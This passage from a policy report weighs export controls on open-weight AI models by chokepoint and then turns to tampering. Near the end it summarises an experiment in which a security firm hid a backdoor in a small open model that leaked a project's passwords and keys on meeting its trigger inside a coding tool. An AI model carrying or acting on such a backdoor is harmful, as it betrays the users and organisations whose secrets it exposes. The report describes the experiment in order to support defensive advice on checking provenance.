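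Downloadable models caught up with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in three of AISI's simulated networks, and Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December, matched Fable 5's overall score. These comparisons don't show that the models are equal at every task, but they suggest that the directive could have delayed access to similar capabilities by no more than about half a year.

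Other governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release their models' weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The White House has a voluntary framework for AI, but The Next Web reported in August that it does not cover open models. Britain and the United States test the leading open models and publish the results, so defenders at least know what capabilities to expect. They published their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

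Developers can take their own precautions before release. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it. However, someone with the weights might restore that ability through further training, and AISI's results show that the model remained good at attacking networks.

### Where export controls can work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. Four possible points of control differ a great deal in what a government can achieve there:

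| Point of control | What an export control can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Slow a foreign developer's training and limit large attacks | Smuggling, and chips rented in other countries |
| Unpublished weights | Make it a crime to send them abroad | A foreign spy has little to fear from the law |
| Access to a closed model | Keep foreign users from its abilities while the gap lasts | False identities, and harm to honest users |
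| Published weights | Almost nothing | Copies are already in many countries |

Chips are the best of these to restrict, because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but some still get past the controls. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. Controls on access have the least certain legal basis, because American officials would have to treat answering a question as exporting a model.

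American export rules generally don't apply to published software, including model weights, and changing the rules would not recall copies people have already downloaded. The US government also can't require a licence from a Chinese company that publishes its own model in China. It can only make such a model harder to train, or persuade the Chinese government that some models are too dangerous for either country to publish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with uranium is useful for chips but misleading for weights, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

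### Tampering and agent takeover

The objection applies to attackers who want a capable model, but not to tampering, which came first in the worked ranking once a free model was available.

Downloadable models make some kinds of tampering easier, because anyone who repackages a model can alter it. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used public data and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the backdoor's trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys.

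In a paper that Markovic summarises, Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

An attacker who takes over an agent also doesn't need a restricted model, because they use the victim's. They may practise on a downloadable model, but the remedies available to the agent's owner stay the same. An owner who runs an open-weight model may have more to do, because the download doesn't include the filters and monitoring that a provider normally supplies.
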